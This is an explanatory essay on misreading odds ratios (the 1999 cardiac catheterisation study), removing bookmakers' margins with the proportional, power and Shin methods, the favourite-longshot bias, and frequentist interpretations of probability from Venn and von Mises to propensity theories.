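In 1999, US newspapers and television misread an odds ratio from a study of how doctors treat chest pain. For *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) recruited 720 doctors at two medical conferences. Each doctor watched a recorded interview with a patient played by one of eight actors, one for each combination of race (black or white), sex (male or female) and age (55 or 70). The actors wore identical gowns and followed the same scripts. The doctor then saw an exercise test result, which always pointed to heart disease, and decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterisation, an examination in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart.

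Because the researchers assigned the cases at random, a consistent difference in referrals would suggest that the patient's race or sex had affected the decision. The doctors referred 90.6% of the white patients and 84.7% of the black patients, and also 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women. The odds of referral were about 9.6 to 1 for white patients and 5.5 to 1 for black patients, so the odds ratio for black patients compared with white patients was 0.57. Schulman and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 0.60 in their abstract but put the referral rates in a table in the body of the article.

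Many journalists read the 0.6 as a ratio of probabilities. ABC's *Nightline* covered the study, and reports spread that doctors were "40% less likely" to refer women and black patients. A newsletter for clinicians, *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), told its readers that black patients received 60% of the referrals that white patients received. *Science Journalism and How To Present Probabilities*, a forum post, quotes a question that the linguistics blog Language Log later asked its readers. If 90.6% of white men were referred, and women and black patients were 60% as likely to be referred, what percentage of women and black patients were referred? Most numerate people would multiply and answer about 54%. The actual figure was 84.7%.

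Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, of Dartmouth Medical School, replied in the same journal that July. Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care* recounts their point that the doctors had referred black patients only 7% less often than white patients (84.7% against 90.6%, a ratio of about 0.93). Nearly nine in ten patients received a referral, and an odds ratio exaggerates differences in events this common. Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) quotes their view that the problems began with the way the original researchers wrote the article, and survived peer review and editing.

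They also objected to how the study grouped patients. Doctors had referred white men, white women and black men at the same rate, 90.6%, and black women at 78.8%. Pooling black women with black men, and then with white women, made it look as though doctors referred black patients and women in general less often. With 180 doctors in each of the four groups, the whole difference came from about 21 fewer referrals for black women than for each other group. Woloshin added that the gap came largely from the actress who played the older black woman.

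Schulman and colleagues reported that black women were the only group with a significantly lower referral rate than white men. They gave this result as an odds ratio too, 0.4, and the clinicians' newsletter reported that black women received 40% as many referrals as white men, when the correct figure was 87%.

"7% less often" is an accurate description of the result, but the result can also be described by counting the patients whom the doctors did not refer. Those rates were 15.3% for black patients and 9.4% for white patients, so black patients were about 63% more likely not to be referred. Both descriptions are true, but they sound so different that either one needs to be given with the percentages. For black women the rate was 21.2%, more than twice that of the other groups. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch recommended reporting the actual rates and accepted that the treatment of black women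 deserved further examination. The journal's editors took responsibility for the coverage, writing that "we should not have allowed the use of odds ratios in the abstract".

### How often people misread odds

Researchers also mistake odds ratios for risk ratios. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites a 2001 review that found this error in 26% of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology. A 2012 review found it in 23.2% of studies on obesity.

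The problem seems to be less widespread in medical trials, but it is sometimes serious. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) examined trials that five leading medical journals published in 2008. Of the 193 trials with a yes-or-no main outcome, only 24 presented an odds ratio for it. In five of these, the odds ratio differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%.

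Readers may mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities even when it is worded correctly. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a study in which people who received a subsidy for malaria tests were 1.45 times as likely to get tested, while the odds ratio was 2.7. Together, these ratios imply that roughly half of the people without the subsidy got tested, compared with nearly three-quarters of those with it. A researcher can correctly write "2.7 times the odds", but according to the paper, journalists and other readers will naturally take this to mean "2.7 times as likely".

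These reviews count errors in published work, but there is little experimental evidence on whether ordinary readers understand a phrase such as "4 to 1 against". The closest experiments concern related ways of presenting a risk. In a preregistered trial, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 329 participants each saw the accuracy of an infection test presented both as odds with likelihood ratios and as natural frequencies, which are counts of people, like the 9 true claims out of 108 in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. Participants found the odds format much harder to understand, with a median rating of −15 compared with 19 for natural frequencies. They also rated the same test as more accurate when they saw it in the odds format (8 compared with −12). These are only ratings, though, and people can find a format difficult and still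 use it correctly.

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* describes another set of experiments, which tested the "1 in *x*" wording that lotteries use. Participants thought the same risk was greater when they saw it as "1 in *x*" than when they saw it as a percentage. The difference was 30 points, compared with 11 for "*x* in 100" and 13 for "*x* in 1000". The smallest risk in that experiment was 0.1%, and the researchers saw signs that the effect might weaken for rarer events, so it may not apply to a lottery jackpot.

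Odds may distort impressions too. Lesser suggested that going from 9:1 to 99:1 in favour seems more dramatic than going from 90% to 99%, although both describe the same change. He did not test this.

### How to quote odds clearly

Anyone quoting odds can prevent most of these misreadings by naming the event, adding "against" or "in favour", and giving the percentage, as in "Harbour Light to win the 3.30: 4 to 1 against (20%)". The percentage lets readers check the odds, and a writer who has mixed up "in" and "to" will often notice the mistake while calculating it. When comparing two groups, it is best to give both percentages before any ratio, as in "doctors referred 84.7% of black patients and 90.6% of white patients".

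Readers who see odds without these details can ask which side risks more money, because in a fair bet that side is more likely to win. If someone betting that a team will win has to risk £2 to gain £1, the team has a 66.7% chance. If they risk £1 to gain £2, it has a 33.3% chance. In the Senate forecast, a person betting on the Republicans at a probability of 74% would have to risk nearly $3 to gain $1, so Wasserstein's "3 to 1" is what a bookmaker would have called roughly 3 to 1 on.

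## How do you remove the bookmaker's margin from quoted odds?

The conversions so far have assumed fair odds. A bookmaker's odds are shorter than fair odds, so they convert to probabilities that are too high and add up to more than 100% across all the runners. To recover realistic chances, you have to decide how much of the excess to subtract from each runner's probability, and the odds alone don't determine that.

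In an imaginary race with three runners, the favourite has a true 50% chance of winning, the second favourite 40% and the outsider 10%.

| | True chance | Fair odds | Quoted odds | Implied probability | Average loss on a £1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 50% | 1/1 | 4/6 | 60% | 16.7p |
| Second favourite | 40% | 6/4 | 1/1 | 50% | 20p |
| Outsider | 10% | 9/1 | 4/1 | 20% | 50p |
| Total | 100% | | | 130% | |

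The implied probability is the chance a horse would need for a bet at the quoted odds to break even. Each of the three horses has a smaller chance than that, so every bet loses money on average. The outsider is by far the worst value, since a £1 bet on it returns £5 one time in ten, or 50p on average. Converting its 4/1 odds directly gives 20%, twice its real chance.

### The overround and the bookmaker's share

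The overround is the amount by which the implied probabilities add up to more than 100%, which here is 30 percentage points. The bookmaker doesn't keep 30% of the money, although people often quote the overround as the profit margin.

Suppose customers stake £60 on the favourite, £50 on the second favourite and £20 on the outsider. Whichever horse wins, the bookmaker pays out £100, because £60 at 4/6, £50 at 1/1 and £20 at 4/1 all return that amount. The bookmaker has taken £130 and keeps £30, which is 30/130, or 23.1%, of the money staked. In general,

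bookmaker's share = overround / (100% + overround).

Whelan, in *How to Calculate the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, warns that many websites and online calculators skip the division by the total. When the implied probabilities total 110%, the bookmaker's share is 9.1%, not 10%, and when they total 150%, it is 33%, not 50%. Whelan uses "overround" for the total, so he would give this race an overround of 1.3.

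The bookmaker is certain to make the 23.1% only if the book is balanced, meaning that the stakes are in proportion to the implied probabilities. If customers staked £100 on each horse, the bookmaker would take £300 but pay out £500 if the outsider won. The average profit would be higher, at 28.9% of stakes, because more of the money would be on the worst bet. Bookmakers seem willing to take risks like this. One piece of evidence, from Whelan (2024), *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, is that customers betting on whether a football match will have more than 2.5 goals overwhelmingly choose "more", and bookmakers accept the imbalance.

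American bookmakers often quote −110 on both sides of a bet they regard as a toss-up. Each side has an implied probability of 110/210, or 52.4%, and the two total 104.8%. If one customer bets $110 on each side, the bookmaker collects $220, pays the winner $210 and keeps $10, or 4.5% of the total staked. A bettor has to win 52.4% of such bets to break even.

The margin grows when bettors combine bets. A single bet at −110 on a toss-up returns 95.45% of the stake on average, so the bookmaker keeps about 4.5%. An accumulator of five independent bets of this kind returns only 79% on average (0.9545⁵), so the bookmaker keeps about 21%.

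### Dividing by the total

The simplest correction is to add up the implied probabilities and divide each one by the total. In the three-horse race this gives 60/130, 50/130 and 20/130, or 46.2%, 38.5% and 15.4%. For the −110 bet it gives 50% on each side.

Whelan shows that this is exactly right if the bookmaker sets every price to keep the same fraction *m* of the stakes on average. A runner with probability *p* then gets decimal odds of (1 − *m*)/*p*, so its implied probability is *p*/(1 − *m*). The true probabilities add up to 1, so the implied ones add up to 1/(1 − *m*), and dividing by this total recovers each *p*.

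The condition fails in the three-horse race because the bookmaker keeps, on average, 16.7% of a bet on the favourite and 50% of a bet on the outsider. Dividing by the total understates the favourite's chance of winning and makes the outsider look about one and a half times as likely to win as it is.

### The power method

The power method raises each implied probability, written as a decimal, to the same exponent *k*, which you choose so that the results add up to 1:

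0.6^*k* + 0.5^*k* + 0.2^*k* = 1.

There is no simple formula for *k*, but you can find it quickly by trial and error or with a spreadsheet. An exponent of 1.3 gives a total of 104.4% and 1.4 gives 97.3%, and the total reaches 100% when *k* is about 1.36. The corrected chances are then 49.9%, 38.9% and 11.2%.

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 shrinks small numbers proportionally more than large ones, so the method suits a bookmaker who takes a larger margin on unlikely runners.

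### Shin's method

The economist Hyun Song Shin derived a similar pattern in the early 1990s by asking how a bookmaker would set prices if some customers already knew the result. In his model, a fraction *z* of the money comes from insiders, who always back the winner, and the rest is spread over the horses in proportion to their true chances.

Insiders hold a larger share of the winning money when a longshot wins than when a favourite does, so the bookmaker protects against them by shortening the odds on longshots the most. If *z* is 15.8% and a horse with an 11.9% chance wins, the winning bets consist of the insiders' 15.8% of all the money staked plus 11.9% of the remaining 84.2%, which is 10.0% of all the money. Insiders then hold about 61% of the winning money. If a horse with a 48.7% chance wins, they hold only about 28%.

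To use the method, write *b* for a horse's implied probability and *T* for the total, both as decimals. Koning and Zijm (2022), in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*, give the corrected probability as

*p* = [√(*z*² + 4(1 − *z*)*b*²/*T*) − *z*] / [2(1 − *z*)].

You guess a value for *z*, work out *p* for every horse and adjust *z* until the probabilities add up to 100%. In this race, a *z* of 0.1 gives a total of 104.9% and 0.2 gives 96.5%. The total reaches 100% when *z* is about 0.158, which gives the horses chances of 48.7%, 39.3% and 11.9%.

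The model also assumes that the bookmaker makes no profit on average, so that whatever ordinary customers lose goes to the insiders. Real bookmakers do make a profit. Flutter, which owns Paddy Power, kept 10.7% of the money staked on sports in the UK and Ireland in 2022 and 11.8% in 2023, according to accounts cited by Whelan (2024). Whelan shows that the zero-profit assumption makes Shin's method find insiders where there are none. For an even-money contest whose implied probabilities total 105%, the method always gives an estimate that insiders placed 5% of the money. For the −110 bet above, the estimate would be 4.8%, even if the bet were on a coin that nobody had yet tossed. So *z* mainly measures the margin, though the formula can still be a useful correction if bookmakers shorten the odds on outsiders for some other reason.

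The next table compares the three methods. The figures in brackets are the average loss on each bet if the estimate were correct, so they show where each method places the margin.

| | Favourite (4/6) | Second favourite (1/1) | Outsider (4/1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the total | 46.2% (23%) | 38.5% (23%) | 15.4% (23%) |
| Power method | 49.9% (17%) | 38.9% (22%) | 11.2% (44%) |
| Shin's method | 48.7% (19%) | 39.3% (21%) | 11.9% (40%) |
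| True chance | 50% (17%) | 40% (20%) | 10% (50%) |

The power method and Shin's method do better here, but only because the example's bookmaker overcharges on the outsider. Each implied probability is exactly ten points too high, so subtracting ten points from each would give the true probabilities. But equal subtraction fails for real longshots. A horse at 33/1 has an implied probability of 2.9%, and subtracting ten points would make it negative.

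### Do bookmakers really charge more on longshots?

Bets on unlikely outcomes usually lose more per pound staked than bets on likely ones, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) traces the first evidence to a 1949 study of horse racing by Richard Griffith, who found that horses with short odds gave bettors better returns than horses with long odds. Even so, none of the groups of bets in the early racetrack evidence made money, including those on favourites (Whelan, 2026, *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets*).

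The largest racetrack study is Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, which covers 5.6 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Betting on horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked. Betting at random lost 23%, and backing the favourite in every race lost 5.5%. A horse at exactly 100/1 needs to win one race in 101 for its backers to break even, and a 61% loss means it wins about one in 259. Snowberg and Wolfers found much the same pattern in Australia and Britain, although two small studies of Hong Kong racing found no bias.

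In *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, Hegarty and Whelan (2023) used modern bookmakers' average closing odds on 84,230 European football matches and 58,112 professional tennis matches. They sorted the bets into ten equal groups by estimated chance of winning. In football, bettors lost 17% of their stakes on the least likely tenth and 2% on the most likely tenth. In tennis, they lost 23% and 3%.

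Because of the bias, the usual margin calculation also understates the average loss of someone who spreads money evenly over the available bets. In the three-horse race, a bettor who puts £1 on each horse loses 28.9% on average, compared with the 23.1% that the formula gives. Hegarty and Whelan found a similar gap in football, where the formula gave an average loss of 6.5% and the actual loss was 7.8%. In tennis, the formula gave 5.4% and the actual loss was about 7.5%.

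The 130% total in the example is far above what these bookmakers charge, since a predicted loss of 6.5% corresponds to a total of about 107%. The predicted loss in football fell from 7.5% in the 2011/12 season to 5.6% in 2021/22, perhaps partly because of competition.

Whelan (2026), in *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, found the bias in golf, ice hockey and American football, but not in American bookmakers' odds on NBA basketball or Major League Baseball. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan found that buyers of cheap contracts on the prediction market Kalshi also lose heavily.

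### Why longshots are bad value

One explanation is that bettors enjoy risk and will accept a worse average return for the chance of an exciting 100/1 winner. Another is that people misjudge small chances and bet on a horse with a 0.4% chance as though it had a 1% chance. Griffith favoured this second explanation. Shin's explanation is that bookmakers are protecting themselves against informed bettors.

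Returns on win bets can't show whether bettors like risk or misjudge the chances, because either could explain any pattern of returns. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore looked at more complicated bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first two horses in order. Backers lose about 18% on horses at any odds between 4/1 and 9/1, which suggests that people judge chances in this range equally well. If misjudgement causes the bias, an exacta with the 4/1 horse first and the 9/1 horse second should give about the same return as the reverse order. If bettors like risk, they should accept a lower return on the less likely order. The prices of exactas and similar bets fitted the misjudgement explanation better.

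This test used American racetracks, which pool the stakes, take a cut and divide the rest among those who backed the winner. The odds depend on how much is bet on each horse, and there is no bookmaker to protect, so Shin's explanation can't account for the bias there. It is doubtful even for bookmakers. In *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, Whelan (2025) argues that a few insiders would barely change the price of longshots relative to favourites, and that a larger number would force the bookmaker to cut all the odds so far that ordinary customers would stop betting.

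Hegarty and Whelan (2026), in *Market structure and prices in online betting markets*, explain the larger margin on longshots without assuming insiders or a taste for risk. They argue that bettors disagree about the chances, and that bookmakers face too little competition to have to offer everyone a good price. Whelan's summary of the same title gives the example of a Burnley supporter who thinks the team has a 30% chance when it really has 20%. The supporter will accept decimal odds as low as 3.33 instead of the fair 5.00, and at 3.33 loses a third of the stake on average. A bettor who puts a team's chance at 80% when it is really 70% will accept odds as low as 1.25 instead of 1.43, and loses only 12.5% on average. A bookmaker can therefore take a much larger margin on the longshot without losing the customer.

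The evidence for this is fairly good. Hegarty and Whelan compared odds on more than 150,000 European football matches in two markets with different levels of competition. The bias was strong in the ordinary market for home wins, draws and away wins. Whelan reports no sign of it in the Asian handicap market, where the weaker team starts with a notional lead in goals and customers shop around for the best price. Competition may also explain the American exceptions, since basketball and baseball have games almost every night and bookmakers have good reason to offer good odds on them to keep regular customers. But a shortage of competing bookmakers can't explain the bias in racetrack pools, so the bias probably has more than one cause.

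### Which correction works best on real results?

Nobody knows the true chances in real sport, so researchers compare corrected probabilities with the results of many events. Koning and Zijm summarise earlier comparisons in football, tennis, horse racing and greyhound racing, in which Shin's method was generally more accurate than dividing by the total. In their own study, they found that Shin's method gave unbiased probabilities in the English Premier League, but favourites in Spain's La Liga won more often than either method implied.

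*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) compared the methods on 90,014 football matches from 2012 to 2024, using odds from five bookmakers. It scored each method by log-loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the method gave to the actual result, averaged over all matches. Lower scores are better, and giving each result a probability of one third would score 1.0986.

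| Bookmaker | Dividing by the total | Shin's method | Power method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00334 |
| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00350 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00455 |
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00431 |
| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00349 |

Dividing by the total performed worst for every bookmaker, and the power method did slightly better than Shin's. The differences are tiny. At Interwetten, where the gap was widest, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual results was 36.58% after dividing by the total and 36.62% with the power method. The choice of method hardly matters for an ordinary football match, but it matters much more for a longshot or a book with a large margin.

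Goto and colleagues also proposed a method that subtracts more percentage points from unlikely outcomes than from likely ones, in proportion to √(1 − *b*). It had the lowest log-loss at three of the five bookmakers. In the three-horse race it gives 51.5%, 40.5% and 8.0%, which is a slight overcorrection.

If you have past results, you can estimate the size of the bias instead of assuming it. Goto and colleagues raised the implied probabilities to a power chosen to fit past matches, then divided each by their sum. An exponent of 1 would mean no bias. Across five bookmakers, the exponent ranged from 1.06 at Pinnacle to 1.15 at Interwetten, so all five took a larger margin on longshots.

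Draws were an exception. They are usually fairly unlikely, so corrections for the bias lower their probabilities. The corrected probabilities tended to predict too few draws, while dividing by the total predicted about the right number at all five bookmakers. A method that suits home and away wins may therefore be wrong for draws.

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, measured the gap between implied and observed win rates directly. They collected closing odds on 479,440 football matches from 2005 to 2015, averaged them across up to 32 bookmakers and converted the averages to implied probabilities. They then grouped similar probabilities together and counted how often the results happened. The observed rates lay almost exactly on straight lines:

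home wins: observed = 1.003 × implied − 3.4 points

draws: observed = 1.081 × implied − 5.7 points

away wins: observed = 1.012 × implied − 3.7 points.

Suppose a match has implied probabilities of 48% for a home win, 28% for a draw and 34% for an away win, which add up to 110%. The lines convert these to 44.7%, 24.6% and 30.7%, which add up to 100%. The line for draws subtracts 5.7 points, but its steeper slope adds some of that back, so the draw loses about 3.3 points, as do the other two outcomes.

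When the gap between implied and actual probability is roughly constant in percentage points, bets on longshots lose a larger share of the stake than bets on favourites, which is a favourite-longshot bias. On the home-win line, backing teams with an implied probability of 80% loses about 4% of stakes, while backing teams at 10% loses about 34%. These figures come from a period when margins were larger, so using them to adjust today's odds would probably overcorrect.

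Kaunitz and colleagues then used the average odds to look for bookmakers whose prices were too generous. They subtracted five percentage points from the average implied probability and bet whenever the best available odds were longer than the fair odds for that reduced probability. In a simulation on the same ten years of closing odds, 56,435 such bets made a profit of 3.5%, while random bets at the best odds lost 3.3%. The strategy also made money over five months of real betting, although some bookmakers severely limited the researchers' accounts within weeks. Ordinary bettors would probably struggle to repeat this, since Hegarty and Whelan point out that the best odds on a match are often promotional offers with low limits on stakes.

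## What does a probability mean as a long-run frequency?

Kaunitz and colleagues corrected bookmakers' odds by counting how often home wins, draws and away wins had happened. On the frequency reading, a probability is itself a share of cases, not just something that counting can check. People who hold this view disagree about which cases to count and whether the cases have to be real.

### Counting actual cases

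The simplest version is finite frequentism, in which the probability of an outcome in a finite reference class is the share of the class in which it actually happens. John Venn took this view in the nineteenth century in *The Logic of Chance*. After discussing the proportions of boys and girls among births, he concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If 512 of 1,000 births are boys, the probability of a boy in that class is 51.2%.

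This view is attractive because anyone can find a probability by counting, and because shares automatically obey the three rules of probability: no share is negative, the whole class is 100%, and the shares of groups that don't overlap add up. Many statisticians and scientists assume something like this view without saying so.

A count is normally evidence about a probability, though, and evidence can mislead. Alan Hájek's *“Mises redux” — Redux* (1996) gives fifteen arguments against finite frequentism, and he repeats several of them in his encyclopedia article. A fair coin sometimes lands heads nine times in ten tosses. A finite frequentist has to say that the probability of heads in those tosses was 90%, which is like saying that a faulty thermometer is always right. A coin tossed an odd number of times can't land heads exactly half the time, so every such coin would be biased by definition.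 A coin that nobody tosses would have no probability of landing heads, although a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter.

Finite frequentism also produces probabilities where most people see none. Hájek groups himself with the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach and Mount Everest. Two of the four are less than seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that Hájek has a 50% probability of being less than seven feet tall.

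### The limit of an endless sequence

Under hypothetical frequentism, the probability of heads is the limit that the share of heads would approach if the tosses went on forever. This removes the difficulties with short runs.

Suppose the first six tosses are tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, heads. After each toss, the share of heads is 0%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60% and 67%. The limit is 1/2 if, for any margin, however small, there is some toss after which the share always stays within that margin of 1/2. The limit can still be 1/2 if nine of the first ten tosses are heads, and even though the share can't be exactly 1/2 after an odd number of tosses. The American philosopher Charles Peirce held in *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903) that "a long run" has to mean an endless run, because nobody can know that a result with a probability of one in eighteen will turn up at exactly that rate in any finite number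 of throws.

The price of the change is that probabilities now depend on tosses that nobody will make.

### Von Mises and the gambler's system

Richard von Mises turned the idea of probability as a limiting frequency into a mathematical theory in 1919. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a lecture he gave in 1940, he said that probability theory deals with mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance or deaths in a large population. He declined to apply it to whether Napoleon was a real person or a myth, because that is an isolated fact and not one of a series.

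His basic object is the collective, an endless sequence of results that satisfies two axioms. The axiom of convergence requires the share of each result to approach a limit, which is its probability. Convergence alone does not make a sequence random. For example, the share of heads approaches 1/2 in a sequence that alternates H, T, H, T for ever.

A sequence of coin tosses can come up heads half the time and still be predictable. Suppose a gambler can bet on heads at even odds before any toss or sit it out. If the results simply alternate, the gambler can bet after every tail and win every time. Now suppose the coin is fair and the gambler bets only after three tails in a row. About one toss in eight follows three tails, and about half of those come up heads, so the gambler bets less often than someone who bets on every toss but does no better on average.

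The axiom of randomness makes the failure of such systems part of the definition. Suppose a rule decides whether to include each result using only its position and the earlier results. If the rule picks out an endless subsequence, the limit in that subsequence must be the same as in the whole sequence. Von Mises called such a rule a place selection. To adapt MacTutor's examples, a gambler could bet on every second toss, on prime-numbered tosses, or on tosses that follow three heads. *Roots of Randomness* sums up the two axioms as global regularity and local irregularity.

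Von Mises saw the axiom as a summary of experience. In a passage quoted in *Law of Excluded Quantum Gambling Strategies* (2018), he pointed to the many "absolutely safe" systems that gamblers had tried at Monte Carlo, all of which sooner or later disappointed their inventors. One popular system is to back whichever side has come up less often so far, in the belief that it is due. That rule uses only past results, so it can't help anyone betting on a collective.

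For any sequence with both heads and tails, some list of positions, such as "tosses 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 and so on", contains all the heads and none of the tails. If every list of positions counted as a rule, no such sequence could pass the test. The mathematicians Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland showed that this problem disappears if the permitted rules can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. For any such list and any limits you choose, there are sequences that have those limits and keep them under every rule in the list. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed a natural list, the rules that a person or machine could apply by a step-by-step calculation.

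With collectives, solving a probability problem means working out the limiting frequencies in one sequence from those in another. Von Mises gave the example of a player who wins single games with probability *p*, and asked how often the player wins a best-of-three set. If *p* is 60%, the answer is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. In real play, a set ends once one side has won two games, so the sets start at different points in the sequence. Von Mises used the randomness of the original sequence to prove that the player would still win 64.8% of them.

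### The law of large numbers

Real sequences are finite, and the main mathematical result about long ones is the law of large numbers, which Jacob Bernoulli first proved in a book published in 1713. If the tosses of a coin are independent and each has the same probability *p* of landing heads, then for any margin above zero, the probability that the share of heads falls within that margin of *p* approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows.

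The size of the typical deviation, which statisticians call the standard deviation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

for *n* tosses. For a fair coin this is 0.5/√*n*, so a hundred times as many tosses make the share of heads ten times as steady.

| Tosses | Typical deviation in the share of heads | Typical deviation in the number of heads | Chance that the share is from 49% to 51% | Chance of exactly half heads |
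|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 5 | 24% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 50 | 96% | 0.80% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 500 | over 99.99% | 0.08% |

As a fair coin is tossed more times, the share of heads tends to get closer to 50%, but the number of heads tends to get further from half the total. Getting exactly half heads becomes less likely, because there are more other totals close to half. So a fair coin tossed a million times will almost certainly fail the finite frequentist's test of fairness, which requires exactly half heads, though it will fail by very little.

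The law of large numbers does not make up for a run of heads with extra tails. Peirce called the common belief that it does "a great mistake" in *Lowell Lecture VI*. After ten heads in a row, the next 990 tosses of a fair coin will contain about 495 heads, which makes about 505 in the first 1,000, or 50.5%. After 10,000 tosses the expected total is 5,005, or 50.05%. On average there are still ten more heads than tails, but those ten are a smaller share of all the tosses.

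### Why the law cannot define probability

The law of large numbers makes it very probable, but not certain, that the share of heads in a long run of tosses will be close to the probability of heads. Anyone who uses the law to define that probability as the number the share gets close to therefore still has to explain what "very probable" means.

Defining probability as a long-run frequency leads to an endless regress. If we toss a fair coin 10,000 times, the share of heads will probably be from 49% to 51%. On the frequency reading, "probably" means that if we repeated the whole experiment many times, the share would fall in that range in about 96% of the batches. But this is again only probable, since an unlucky series of batches could give a different figure. Explaining that probability takes a long run of series of batches, and so on. The law of large numbers also assumes that the tosses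 are independent and have the same probability of heads, and neither assumption makes sense until we know what a probability is.

Under a stronger form of the law, the share of heads in an endless sequence of tosses is "almost certain" to approach *p*, meaning that the exceptional sequences form a set of measure zero, roughly a set with no size. Von Mises objected that a set of sequences has a size only after somebody has chosen a way to measure it. Suppose we write 1 each time a die shows a six and 0 each time it shows any other face. One common measure treats 1 and 0 as equally likely, so the sequences whose share of ones does not approach 1/2 have measure zero. That would make it almost certain that a fair die shows a six half the time. To get the right answer of 1/6, we need a measure that gives a six a probability of 1/6, which is the number we were trying to define.

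Von Mises avoided the circle by making the limit an axiom. Bernoulli's theorem then becomes a statement about frequencies. If you cut a collective into batches of 10,000, the share of unusual batches also has a limit, and that limit is small. Von Mises could point to proofs that unusual batches of any length are compatible with a limit for the whole sequence, which critics had denied. However, his axiom rules out a fair coin landing heads for ever, which most people regard as possible. According to Hájek, this could happen, although it is extremely unlikely. On von Mises's definition, a coin that did so would have had a probability of heads of 1.

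### The single case

Suppose somebody tosses a new coin once and then melts it down. The share of heads is either 0 or 1, so finite frequentism gives heads a probability of 0 or 1, whatever the coin was like. The same goes for an election, the last game of a basketball final or Harbour Light's race on Saturday. A longer series doesn't entirely remove the problem, because a thousand tosses are also one trial of the experiment "toss this coin a thousand times", and the actual result of that trial would have probability 1.

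Von Mises accepted that a single event has no probability in itself, which is why he refused to apply the death rate among insured men to "Mr. X". In his view, an event has a probability only as a member of a definite sequence, and if it belongs to two sequences it may have two probabilities. He compared the word "probability" with "energy", which people use in everyday speech in ways that the physicists' definition doesn't cover, and this is no objection to physics. His position is consistent, but it gives no meaning to a racegoer's statement that Harbour Light has a 20% chance, and the racegoer presumably means something by it.

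Other philosophers have tried to give single events probabilities while keeping the connection with frequencies. Karl Popper was interested in statements from quantum physics, such as that a particular radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. In 1957 he proposed that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of an experimental arrangement to produce results with a certain frequency when the experiment is repeated. The arrangement has this tendency even if it is used only once, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Donald Gillies has a similar theory, in which the arrangement tends to produce frequencies roughly equal to the probabilities over long but finite runs.

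Strictly, these long-run propensities belong to the repeatable arrangement, not to Saturday's toss. Ronald Giere went further and gave each toss its own tendency to land heads, with a strength of 1/2. But it is unclear why tendencies of strength 1/2 should produce heads half the time, and Gillies objects that nobody can test a claim about a single toss. Critics also doubt that the word "propensity" explains much, and compare it to Molière's joke about a doctor who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

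Paul Humphreys found a further problem in 1985. Bayes' rule turns the probability of a positive test given illness into the probability of illness given a positive test. A sick patient may well have a tendency to test positive, but a positive test has no tendency to have come from a sick patient, because an effect can't produce its cause. So at least some probabilities are not propensities. Long-run propensities still seem sensible for dice and radium atoms. They are less helpful with Harbour Light, because nobody can say exactly which arrangement of horses, ground and weather would have to be repeated.

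David Lewis took a different approach, known as the best-system account. On this account, the real chances are the probabilities in whichever theory summarises the whole history of the world with the best combination of simplicity, breadth and fit with the facts. A theory with probabilities fits the facts well if it makes the actual history relatively probable.

Suppose people toss a certain kind of coin 1,000 times and get 503 heads. A theory that gives heads a probability of 50.3% makes that exact record about 2% more probable than a theory that gives it 50%. The gain in fit is tiny, and the 50% theory is simpler and covers other kinds of coin too, so it should be the better theory overall. It also gives a probability of 50% to a coin that is tossed once and then melted down, because it covers that coin too. It doesn't base the probability of a person's height on a list that includes the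 Eiffel Tower, because adding such lists would complicate the theory for almost no benefit. In Carl Hoefer's variant, chances don't have to come from laws of nature, so there can be a chance that a train will be late, and perhaps that a horse will win.

This clearly improves on simple counting. But Lewis himself worried that the trade-off between simplicity and the other virtues might depend on human psychology, and Hájek argues that the main fault of frequentism remains. If every fair coin in history had happened to land heads unusually often, the best summary would wrongly give heads a probability above 50%.

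### One person's chance of reaching 80

Hájek considers his own probability of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of men, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. The share who reach 80 presumably differs from class to class, so the frequency reading gives him one probability as a man, another as a non-smoker and another as a male non-smoker, but no single probability of his own.

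Hájek could use the narrowest class that fits him, but narrower classes have fewer people to count, so their figures are less reliable. By the formula for the typical deviation, if the true figure is 50%, the observed share will typically be off by about half a percentage point among 10,000 people and about ten points among 25. A class defined by everything about Hájek contains only him, which brings back the problem of the single case. In practice people use the narrowest class with decent figures, and two careful people may choose different classes.

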